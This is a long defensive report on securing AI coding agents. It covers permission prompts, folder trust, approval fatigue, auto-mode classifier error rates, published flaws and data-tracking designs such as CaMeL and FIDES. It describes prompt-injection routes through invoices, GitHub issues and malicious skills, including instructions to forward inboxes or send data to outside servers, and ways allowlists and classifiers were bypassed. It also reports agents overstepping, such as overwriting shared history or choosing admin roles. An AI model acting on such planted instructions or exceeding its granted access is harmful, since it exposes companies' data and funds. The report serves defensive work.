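An employee who chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command approves every similar command in that project in advance. In a 2025 paper, Schmotz and colleagues found that approving a harmless action this way can also approve related harmful ones.

Some saved rules cover far more than their wording suggests. Anthropic warns that a rule for a program designed to start other programs covers whatever that program starts. Similarly, a rule that permits an interpreter, which runs code in a language such as Python, covers anything that someone can write in that language.

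Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. That includes 5% with a rule for any shell command and another 43% with a rule for an interpreter. It also reports that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. In those sessions the employee has given up most of her chances to stop a harmful action before it begins.

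### Trusting a folder once

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ask the user whether to trust a project folder, then remember the answer. Suppose an employee trusts an invoice project's folder in March. In June, someone takes over a contractor's account and adds a hook to the project's settings that copies the employee's passwords to an outside server. The agent runs the hook in her next session without asking again, because she has already trusted the folder.

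According to Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, researchers reported this behaviour to all three vendors and published it in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI classed the report as informational, and Google declined to fix the behaviour. As Antunovic summarises their position, trust in a folder includes later changes to its files, and asking users at the start of every session would make the products unusable.

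The vendors are right that people who are asked every morning soon say yes automatically, but the program could ask less often. Antunovic proposes that it store a hash of the files that affect security and ask again only if one of them changes, with a summary of the difference. He expects most developers to see this question once a month at most. He sells software that scans such files, and his estimate may be low for a busy project. The hash would also miss a change to a script that a hook calls, unless that script is hashed too. His proposal still suits shared folders better than permanent trust, because the program would ask the employee again when there is something new to judge.

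Anthropic has already reduced what a trusted folder can do, since its settings can no longer turn off permission prompts altogether.

Whether a user has trusted a project also affects what counts as a security flaw. IT Brief Australia reports on work by Plaskett of the security firm NCC Group, who tries to separate intended behaviour from vulnerabilities in coding agents. Running a project's code may be normal after the user has trusted the project and a serious flaw before then. That makes the user's click in the trust dialog important, but the dialog itself can be faulty. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* attributes one such problem to a regression in Claude Code's trust dialog and to inconsistent treatment of settings from different levels. A downloaded project could run code outside any sandbox after a single keypress, or with no keypress on automated build machines.

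### Approval fatigue

Even a clear and complete prompt protects the company only if someone reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. It attributes this partly to approval fatigue, where people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

The rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of prompts if only one in 100 concerned a dangerous command. Anthropic's comparison with plan approvals is stronger evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to read.

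Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's software check.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
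|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers caught 6, or about 5%. A company that used both checks would therefore have gained very little from the human one. Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

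A vendor published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no data of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose customers depend on the database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

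### A classifier in the employee's place

Auto mode uses a language model, called a classifier, to decide whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and extended this to most of its apps on those plans in late October. Enterprise administrators could still choose, though Anthropic plans to make auto mode their default too.

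Most calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code immediately runs read-only calls, calls that match a user's allow rule, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. It does not apply allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule for the Python interpreter. The classifier checks the remaining calls in two passes. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, a slower pass reasons about it and makes the final decision.

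The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Text in an invoice therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't use its explanations to get an action approved. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them. If the agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the classifier also checks the handover, because the sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction as though it came from the user.

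This design would help if small print in an invoice led the agent to upload the supplier list to an unknown website. The employee asked only for the week's invoices, so the upload would look wrong whatever prompted it. Within Anthropic, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the classifier blocked the agent because it chose a role with full administrative control.

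The classifier would be less useful in two situations from the finance department. In the first, the team's allow rule for the email tool doesn't let the agent run arbitrary code, so by Anthropic's description the rule would still take effect before the call reaches the classifier, and the misdirected summary would go out as before. In the second, the employee asks the agent to enter new invoices and update any supplier details that have changed. A fraudulent invoice contains a new bank account number, and the agent's call to save it fits the request. The classifier doesn't receive the invoice, so it can't determine where the number came from. Anthropic acknowledges this loss of information and accepts it in order to keep hostile text out.

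### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast pass alone and for the two passes together.

| Measure | Fast pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, from 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

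The slower pass cuts wrongful blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless calls, but the classifier then misses about two and a half times as many real dangerous actions. The 17% rate represents about 9 of 52 cases, a small sample, so a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The request refers to the right piece of work but doesn't mention overwriting anything. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good. The consent gap remains in these cases, except that a classifier rather than an employee misjudges how much a few words permitted.

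The classifier can also lack facts about the company. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it has too little information about the environment. Administrators can supply some of those facts by listing the servers and services their company trusts.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with invented cases, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project it protects. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that improvement came on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

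Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because attacks on the same models without extra safeguards succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The effect of an automatic reviewer was clearer in Codex, where attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since changed its reviewer.

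Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose the two modes for different kinds of work, and a model graded the sessions, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skip prompts and arguably a step backwards for people who read every one carefully. The August study suggests that few people read them that carefully. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a payment to a supplier's new bank account warrants the same review.

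### Written rules that no program enforces

Many users also write prohibitions into standing instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. The agent reads these rules but can ignore them, as it did at PocketOS. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) measured how many of the security rules in such files have a built-in control that would enforce them. An automatic classifier put the share at 16.6%. Two people then independently labelled a sample of 180 items. Their labels showed that the classifier had missed no matches, but only 35% of the matches it reported were correct. The true share would therefore be about 6% (16.6% × 0.35).

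The classifier often matched a sentence to a permission rule based only on a command or file name that the rule could block. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects. Even with such generous matching, the classifier found a match for only 6.9% of rules about authorisation or approval. The finance team might write that the agent must never change bank details until someone has confirmed them by phone. A permission rule can block every change or prompt the user about every change, but it can't check whether anyone made the call.

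### Agents in build pipelines

Software companies also run agents with no employee present, for example in a build pipeline, which is a set of automatic jobs that test, package and publish software. These jobs often start when someone proposes a change or reports a problem, and an agent might review the changes or sort the reports. On a public project, any stranger can send the agent text by submitting a change or report, and the machine that runs the job may hold secrets such as the token for publishing new versions. An administrator approved the job when setting it up but doesn't see the individual runs.

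If nobody can answer a prompt, the agent program has to treat the missing answer as either yes or no. Claude Code's auto mode treats it as no. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it normally asks the user, but in an unattended run it ends the process. Gemini CLI used to treat a missing answer to its trust prompt as yes.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, a single malicious GitHub issue (a public problem report) could let an outsider run code, steal credentials or tamper with software that others install. All three vendors released mitigations, including for OpenAI's Codex.

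Google and Anthropic had already published advisories. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces Google's advisory of 24 April, and Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-12537. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), published on 23 June, is the official record of Anthropic's flaw, CVE-2026-54316. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* describes another flaw in Claude Code that Microsoft researchers found.

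| Product | Check that failed | What an outsider could gain | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Folder trust, which unattended runs granted automatically | Running code through settings in the submitted files | 0.39.1 |
| Gemini CLI | Tool allowlist, which the mode without prompts ignored | Running commands the administrator had not listed | 0.39.1 |
| Claude Code (CVE-2026-54316) | Destination allowlist, which covered a whole website | Files, command output and other data the agent could read | 2.1.163 |
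| Claude Code (Microsoft's finding) | Isolation, which covered the shell but not the file-reading tool | Secrets in the job's environment | 2.1.128 |

Gemini CLI's allowlist, a precaution Google recommended, failed in the mode that runs without prompts. If an administrator allowed one shell command, the agent could run any other. Someone who wanted the agent to sort public reports might therefore have permitted a few harmless commands and expected the program to refuse the rest, when it would not. The advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.

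With Google's fix, an unattended run no longer loads a folder's settings until an administrator declares the folder trusted. Google warns that some pipelines will fail until someone does this. For jobs that read strangers' text, Google tells administrators to secure the workflow before declaring the folder trusted. This is an improvement because a person is now responsible for the decision, but the declaration still covers everything that strangers submit afterwards.

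In Anthropic's case, neither the user nor the administrator had approved the destination. Claude Code's default list of permitted addresses included all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Requests to the site caused no prompt and bypassed any tool restrictions the user had set. As with Cowork's uploads, permission for a site included accounts an attacker controlled. MITRE's record gives the flaw a medium severity of 6.0, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had noted no exploitation when it assessed it in June. The two vendors' scores come from different versions of the scoring system, so they aren't directly comparable.

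GitLab, which carries Anthropic's advisory, notes that users with automatic updates had already received the fix. Others had to install it themselves. Google likewise asks companies that have pinned their pipelines to one version of Gemini CLI to upgrade.

trackr.live reports that the researcher RyotaK found about fifty ways around the agent's permission and command controls. This suggests a general weakness more than an isolated error, so more fixes may follow.

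### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In February 2026, attackers compromised one of the project's automated workflows that ran Claude Code, according to trackr.live, which draws on The Hacker News and RyotaK. This led to the theft of a token for publishing Cline on npm. Someone used the token to release a malicious version, 2.3.0, containing a second agent that the project had not authorised.

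Version 2.3.0 of Cline was available for about eight hours. Developers who installed it had agreed to run Cline, but they also received another agent. They had no part in setting up the workflow and could not see that it had failed. A company that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided it.

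## Approvals that limit purpose, data and action

Developers who had approved Cline received a second agent through an update because their approval didn't limit what updates could install. An approval could specify what an extension is for, which data it may use and where it may send that data. These limits protect a company only if software outside the model enforces them. The simplest controls apply one set of limits to a whole session. More precise controls vary the limits according to which skill is running, where the data came from or what the user asked for.

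### Sandboxes

A program has to go through the operating system to open a file or connect to a network. Inside a sandbox, the operating system refuses any request not on a fixed list, however the model worded the command. A sandbox can limit network access by blocking direct connections and sending permitted traffic through a proxy, a relay program that checks each destination against an allowlist.

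Suppose a supplier's PDF exploits an unknown flaw in the invoice skill's extraction script. The attacker's code runs, but the sandbox lets the script read only the invoice folder and write only to a working folder, and it blocks all network connections. The code therefore can't open payroll files or send anything out, even if nobody recognises the attack. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that limits skills' actions, but the paper leaves unknown flaws in outside packages to sandboxes, dependency checks and network filters.

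Somebody has to list the folders and addresses that each kind of work needs, and employees' tasks fail when the list is too short. Claude Code's sandbox does not cover the accounting server or the email tool, which need their own controls. A sandbox around the email tool would have to allow access to the company's mail server, so it would not stop an email to a stranger, which passes through the same server as one to the finance team.

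Because isolation varies between products, an administrator who relies on a sandbox should approve the skill for a particular product and configuration.

### Permissions for each skill

Pan and colleagues built SkillGuard to tie permissions to skills instead of sessions. Each skill comes with a manifest that lists the permissions it needs, such as reading files or posting to the web, and marks each as allowed, denied or subject to the user's confirmation. The manifest can also restrict a permission to certain folders. When the agent loads the skill, SkillGuard adds these entries to the session's policy. A hook then checks every tool call against the policy and blocks calls that need an undeclared permission.

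Shell commands need an extra step because one command can do many things. SkillGuard has a second language model read the command and any scripts it refers to, then infer the permissions they require. If that analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

The researchers tested SkillGuard with 50 context-dependent and 50 plainly harmful attacks from Skill-Inject, the benchmark of harmful instructions planted in skills. The table gives results without and with SkillGuard. The last column shows how often the agent finished the user's own task while a context-dependent attack was present.

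| Agent and model | Context-dependent attacks that worked | Plainly harmful attacks that worked | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

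SkillGuard stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Many of the rest used permissions the skill had properly declared. In one case, a skill for sending email contained an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, which requires the same permissions as sending one message. In another, the agent replaced politically sensitive words in a document it was allowed to edit. A false ledger entry by the invoice skill would get past SkillGuard for the same reason. Pan and colleagues suggest naming permitted web addresses in the manifest, which would help prevent the inbox forwarding but not the document edit.

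The test automatically approved every confirmation request for a declared permission, so an attentive user might have stopped more attacks. But two of the researchers wrote the manifests by hand from the clean version of each skill, whereas a dishonest publisher could declare more permissions than the skill needs. An administrator would therefore have to review the manifest too. Checking permissions raised token use by 24.7% on average and increased the time Codex took per run from 190 to 365 seconds.

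Separate manifests don't by themselves solve the problem of skills that are dangerous together. If the session's policy contains every loaded skill's permissions, the contracts skill contributes access to confidential prices and the messaging plugin contributes the ability to send them. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes the opposite rule. If Pᵢ is the set of permissions in skill i's manifest, the agent may by default use only those that all n loaded skills share:

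P_default = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

The user must also hold these permissions. The contracts skill and the messaging plugin have no permission in common, so the agent would need further approval to use either while both are loaded. This prevents the theft of prices, but it also interrupts an employee who legitimately wants to send a colleague a comparison. The set of shared permissions can only shrink as the agent loads more skills, so people would see more approval prompts and probably read fewer of them. The design puts the resulting limit into the model's context, but the limit is binding only if a program also checks each call against it.

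### Structured arguments

A structured tool takes each value in a separate field with a fixed type, unlike a shell command. The accounting server could require a supplier from the company's list, an invoice number, a date and an amount, and reject anything else. In the study of honest skills, starting programs directly instead of through a shell already stopped most planted commands.

Types also limit how much an outsider can communicate through a field. A field with k permitted values carries at most log₂ k bits of information, so a yes-or-no field carries at most one bit and a choice among 200 suppliers at most about 7.6. An attacker can't fit an instruction to email the ledger into either field, but can still cause the agent to choose the wrong supplier. Free-text fields, such as the body of the summary email, have no comparable limit.

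The skill's author has to do extra work to define the fields and decide how to handle unusual cases. According to Li and colleagues, the typed interface of MCP servers preserves part of the boundary between instructions and data that skills lack. The invoice skill can gain this advantage by making every ledger entry through a typed tool, while keeping its procedure in ordinary language.

### How CaMeL tracks data

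Schmotz and colleagues note that OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications. Many defences against it try to recognise planted instructions. A system that tracks data limits what outside text can affect, even if nobody recognises that text as an attack.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one of the best-known systems of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models. A planning model decides which tools to use but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. If the employee asked CaMeL to enter this week's invoices and send the finance mailbox a summary, it would work as follows:

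1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program lists the new invoices, gets the amount from each, adds the entries and sends the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs an amount, the interpreter gives the invoice to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
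4. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record its origin, and carries the tags over to anything the program computes from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the company's policies on the arguments and their tags. It blocks the call if a policy forbids it.

Small print in an invoice can make the quarantined model return a false amount, but it can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the invoice. If the program takes the recipient's address from an invoice, though, the supplier controls where the summary goes without changing any steps. The tags protect against this by letting a policy refuse to send ledger figures to an address that came from an invoice.

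CaMeL's published results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while planting instructions in the data they read. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. One of the three removed unneeded tools, another marked outside text as data, and the third repeated the user's request after that text.

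Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, later reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models and found a much larger drop in completed ordinary tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5%) with each model. With the policies off, it completed roughly twice as many, and a few attacks succeeded. Banking may be an especially hard case because many of its tasks, like the finance department's, require the agent to act on what a document says.

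### How FIDES uses labels

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last, as an ordinary agent does. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read them. If the agent combines two pieces, x and y, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are

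readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose finance staff and auditors may read the ledger, and finance staff and suppliers may read a price list. Then only finance staff may read a summary based on both.

With the invoice skill, FIDES would work as follows:

1. A tool returns an invoice with the label "untrusted". FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, so the model's context stays trusted.
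2. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.
3. To get the amount, it sends the variable to a quarantined model. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, which is also untrusted.
4. If the next step depends on the invoice, the planning model can ask for a restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether the supplier disputes an earlier payment, and read that answer.
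5. Before a tool call with consequences, FIDES checks that the decision to make it came from a trusted context. Before a call that sends data, it checks that every recipient may read them.

A company can relax the trust rule for a yes-or-no answer, since one bit is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. Costa and colleagues left this option out of their evaluation because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

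On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without policy checks. With the checks on, neither agent let an attack through, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or their policies allowed. The checks therefore provided the guarantee, and FIDES's variables let the agent finish more tasks under them. The table shows this as the percentage of tasks completed with OpenAI's GPT-4o when there was no attack.

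| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed an average of 50.0% of tasks across the four areas, compared with 41.9% for an ordinary agent under the same checks and 84.3% for an unprotected one. A company that switched from an unprotected agent to FIDES would therefore see its completion rate fall by about 34 points, although Costa and colleagues emphasise the 8-point gain over the ordinary agent under the same checks. Better models reduce the loss. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at using the variables. Both models are now old, so the loss may be smaller today.

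Some of the loss was deliberate. Many banking tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the checks stopped it from making payments or changing account details based on those instructions.

### Successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tags can miss a leak. Suppose a program sets a variable to "high" and then changes it to "low" if a confidential price is below a limit. When the price is above the limit, the second instruction never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as confidential. Anyone who receives its value still learns that the price isn't below the limit. The researchers designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and produced a computer-checked proof that its labels prevent such leaks.

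They also used that language to build an agent called Randori, and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Randori's plans can include an explicit step that marks an untrusted value as trusted. This step makes more tasks possible, and an auditor can see where a plan used it.

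In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task and an attack, the attack needed a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain. Those attacks failed because the model had planned before reading any outside text. Labels mattered in the other 47 pairings. Both successful attacks used the same task, in which the agent had to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents.

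Other work extends CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* considers several agents working together. One agent can receive an instruction hidden in a database as data, then pass it on in a message that a second agent's planning model reads directly. A plugin with sub-agents could have the same problem. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the plan before it runs. CaMeL checks policies only at each tool call, so it might enter half the invoices before a policy blocks it from sending the summary.

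### Can an approved skill supply the plan?

Schmotz and colleagues object that CaMeL and FIDES don't fit skills. Both designs assume that trusted sources, such as the user's request, can determine what the agent does, but an agent that opens a skill takes on new instructions partway through a task. If an employee types only "process this week's invoices", the planning model needs SKILL.md to plan the steps. The model can't safely follow the file unless the file is trusted, and trusting it lets its author change the plan.

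One option is for the planning model to treat SKILL.md like the employee's request, since the company has already reviewed the invoice skill. The model would read both and write the plan before the agent opens an invoice, so the agent would read a supplier's small print too late for it to add a step.

This answer protects against hostile invoices but not against a hostile skill. If a reviewer misses the presentation skill's instruction to back up documents to an outside server, the upload becomes part of a trusted plan. A confidentiality label on the document could still block the upload, because the server isn't a permitted reader. A company that has approved the server would add it to the permitted readers, and the same skill would work there. The label therefore records whether the company has approved the server, which a marketplace reviewer doesn't know.

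The trusted text has to include the skill's description. Costa and colleagues assume that system messages are trustworthy, and these include every installed skill's description. Schmotz and colleagues found that attacks succeeded over 10 percentage points more often on average when the attacker could also add a sentence to the description. An administrator who reviewed only the body of SKILL.md would miss that sentence.

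Timing also matters, because an agent may pick a skill after reading a supplier's email. Choosing all the skills at the start would be safer. If the agent has to choose later, a quarantined model could read the email and return one name from the approved list. With 20 approved skills, its answer carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. An attacker could trigger the wrong approved skill but couldn't supply new instructions.

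The skill must also contain all its own instructions. Garby and colleagues describe a task in which the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow it precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever tool calls the file named. With the policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could direct the agent. A skill that tells the agent to follow an outside web page gives whoever controls that page the same opportunity, as AIR's landing-page skill did.

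Even a correct and complete skill can be carried out in more than one way. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) notes that an agent may choose other tools, change the order of steps or build a different workflow for the same goal. A review of SKILL.md therefore doesn't cover the program that a planning model later writes from it. For routine invoices, the company could review that program once and reuse it. The agent would be less able to handle a disputed bill, so an employee would have to start a separate task for it.

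A company can therefore answer the objection for skills like the invoice skill by treating an approved skill as trusted, if it pins the version, keeps all the instructions inside the folder and has the agent choose the skill before it reads outside text. How well this would work in practice is uncertain, because the results for CaMeL, FIDES and Randori come from AgentDojo, which, as Pan and colleagues point out, places its attacks in tool calls and not in skills.

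### Permissions for the current task

A permission that suits a skill may still be too broad for a particular request. Wu and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST applies least privilege to users and to the processes acting for them, so an agent's access should change with its task.

The researchers turn this into a test of each action a under a user's request p. In simplified notation:

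Excessive(a, p) = Sensitive(a) ∧ (¬Authorised(a, p) ∨ Unnecessary(a, p))

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out and running commands. Such an action is unnecessary if the agent can do everything the user asked without it. For example, an agent needs to add ledger entries when an employee asks it to enter this week's invoices, but if she asks only how much the company owes a supplier, adding an entry is both unnecessary and unauthorised.

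One skill they found tracks periods of focused work. To graph the past seven days for a user, the agent only has to read local records. But the skill also instructs it to send the report, network settings and traces of the user's command history to an outside Telegram account.

SkillScope looks for such actions before a company uses a skill. It maps the skill's instructions and code as a graph of actions and marks the actions that don't seem to fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates user requests, runs the skill on them, and repeats each run without the suspect action. If the request didn't authorise the action or the task succeeds without it, SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the action happens only for requests that call for it.

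Wu and colleagues applied SkillScope to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 (9.6%). On 200 human-labelled skills, SkillScope had an F1 score of 94.53%, which combines the share of excessive skills a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In tests, rewriting reduced the excessive actions agents took by 88.56%, and the agents still completed every legitimate task.

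These results depend on the requests SkillScope generated, and an employee may ask for something different. A rewritten skill is also new content, so the company has to review and pin it again. Checking each action during the employee's session avoids both problems, but the check has to interpret her request while she waits, as Claude Code's action classifier does.

Language models have only a limited ability to set narrow permissions themselves. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) studied agents that delegate work to sub-agents and decide which files and tools each may use. Records of successful runs are poor training data for this because they show which files a sub-agent opened but not which it needed. The researchers therefore used skills, whose step-by-step procedures indicate the files and tools each step requires. They generated 4,413 example runs and kept the 2,871 that a second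 model judged correct.

Training on these examples made a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters grant permissions more precisely. Its benchmark score for file permissions, which is lower when the agent grants access the sub-agent doesn't need, rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, and its score for tools rose from 59.9% to 73.3%. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 45.0% to 56.6%, so narrower permissions didn't reduce the amount of work done. But the trained model still granted a good deal of unneeded access, so a company should set a limit on access that the model can't widen.

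### An approval record for the invoice skill

An administrator can write these limits down when approving a skill. The premises in the sample record below come from the argument from approval: correct review (1), the reviewed version (2), narrow permission (3), the intended purpose and input (4), safe combinations (5) and a final check by a person or rule (6). The last column refers to the products described earlier, mainly Claude Code.

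| Field | Entry for the invoice skill | Premises it supports | Can current products enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The plugin's commit, and a hash of every file in the skill's folder | 2 | Yes, if the agent verifies pinned commits |
| Dependencies | A lock file covering the extraction script and the accounting server | 2 | Yes, through the installer, not the agent |
| Purpose | Entering new invoices from existing suppliers, dated this financial year | 1, 4 | No, but the accounting server can check parts of it |
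| Permitted callers | Finance staff who ask for the skill by name; no unattended runs or requests from other agents | 4, 6 | Partly, through team settings and by turning off automatic selection |
| Tools | The extraction script; viewing, adding and correcting ledger entries; email | 3, 5 | Partly, because the rules cover the session and not the skill |
| Data | The invoice folder and the ledger; invoices count as untrusted, and only finance staff may read ledger figures | 3, 4, 5 | Folders for shell commands, but not trust or reader labels |
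| Destinations | The accounting server and the finance mailbox | 3, 5, 6 | Network addresses for shell commands; recipients need a hook or a narrower email tool |
| Actions that need a person | Correcting an entry, or adding one above €10,000 | 6 | Whole tools, through ask rules; amounts need a hook |
| Expiry | 90 days after approval | 1, 5 | Not through the skill's header or the common plugin manifest |
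| Triggers for fresh review | A new hash, owner or server tool; a new extension in the same sessions; a change in who reads the mailbox; an incident | 1, 2, 5 | Only for a changed hash |

The record doesn't include changing bank details or approving payments, so the administrator should deny the agent the tools for both. A fraudster's invoice could still lead to a false entry, but the agent couldn't redirect the payment. Someone in the finance team would have to change the account number, and could first call the supplier on a number the company already has.

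The purpose field is the hardest to enforce because the model interprets it. Some of it can be written as rules that ordinary software can check. The accounting server could reject an invoice whose supplier isn't on the company's list, whose date falls outside the financial year or whose number is already in the ledger. Those rules would have stopped the agent from entering last year's invoices from the auditors' folder, however the model interpreted the employee's request. They wouldn't stop a false invoice with a new number that a criminal sent from a listed supplier's hacked mailbox.

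Tool and destination limits work best if the invoice skill runs in its own session. Otherwise, a hook that restricts email to the finance mailbox also blocks another skill that legitimately writes to customers. SkillGuard shows that hooks can load permissions for a particular skill, so a company could build skill-specific limits without waiting for the vendor. It would have to maintain the manifests that list those permissions, though. The manifests Pan and colleagues wrote average 7.4 permissions each, so a company with 20 skills would have about 150 entries to maintain.

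*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes two further controls that would make the approval record more useful. An eligibility gate assesses each skill before the model can choose it. The gate could exclude a skill whose approval has expired or that the current employee isn't allowed to use. The second control lists the skill files and versions involved in each run, which an inventory of installed skills can't show. An investigator could compare this list with the approval record to check quickly whether the agent ran the approved version.

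Some triggers for reviewing a skill again depend on people who never deal with agents. If an IT administrator gives an outside bookkeeper access to the finance mailbox, no hash or address changes. That review will happen only if someone has told the administrator that the skill's approval depends on who can read that mailbox.
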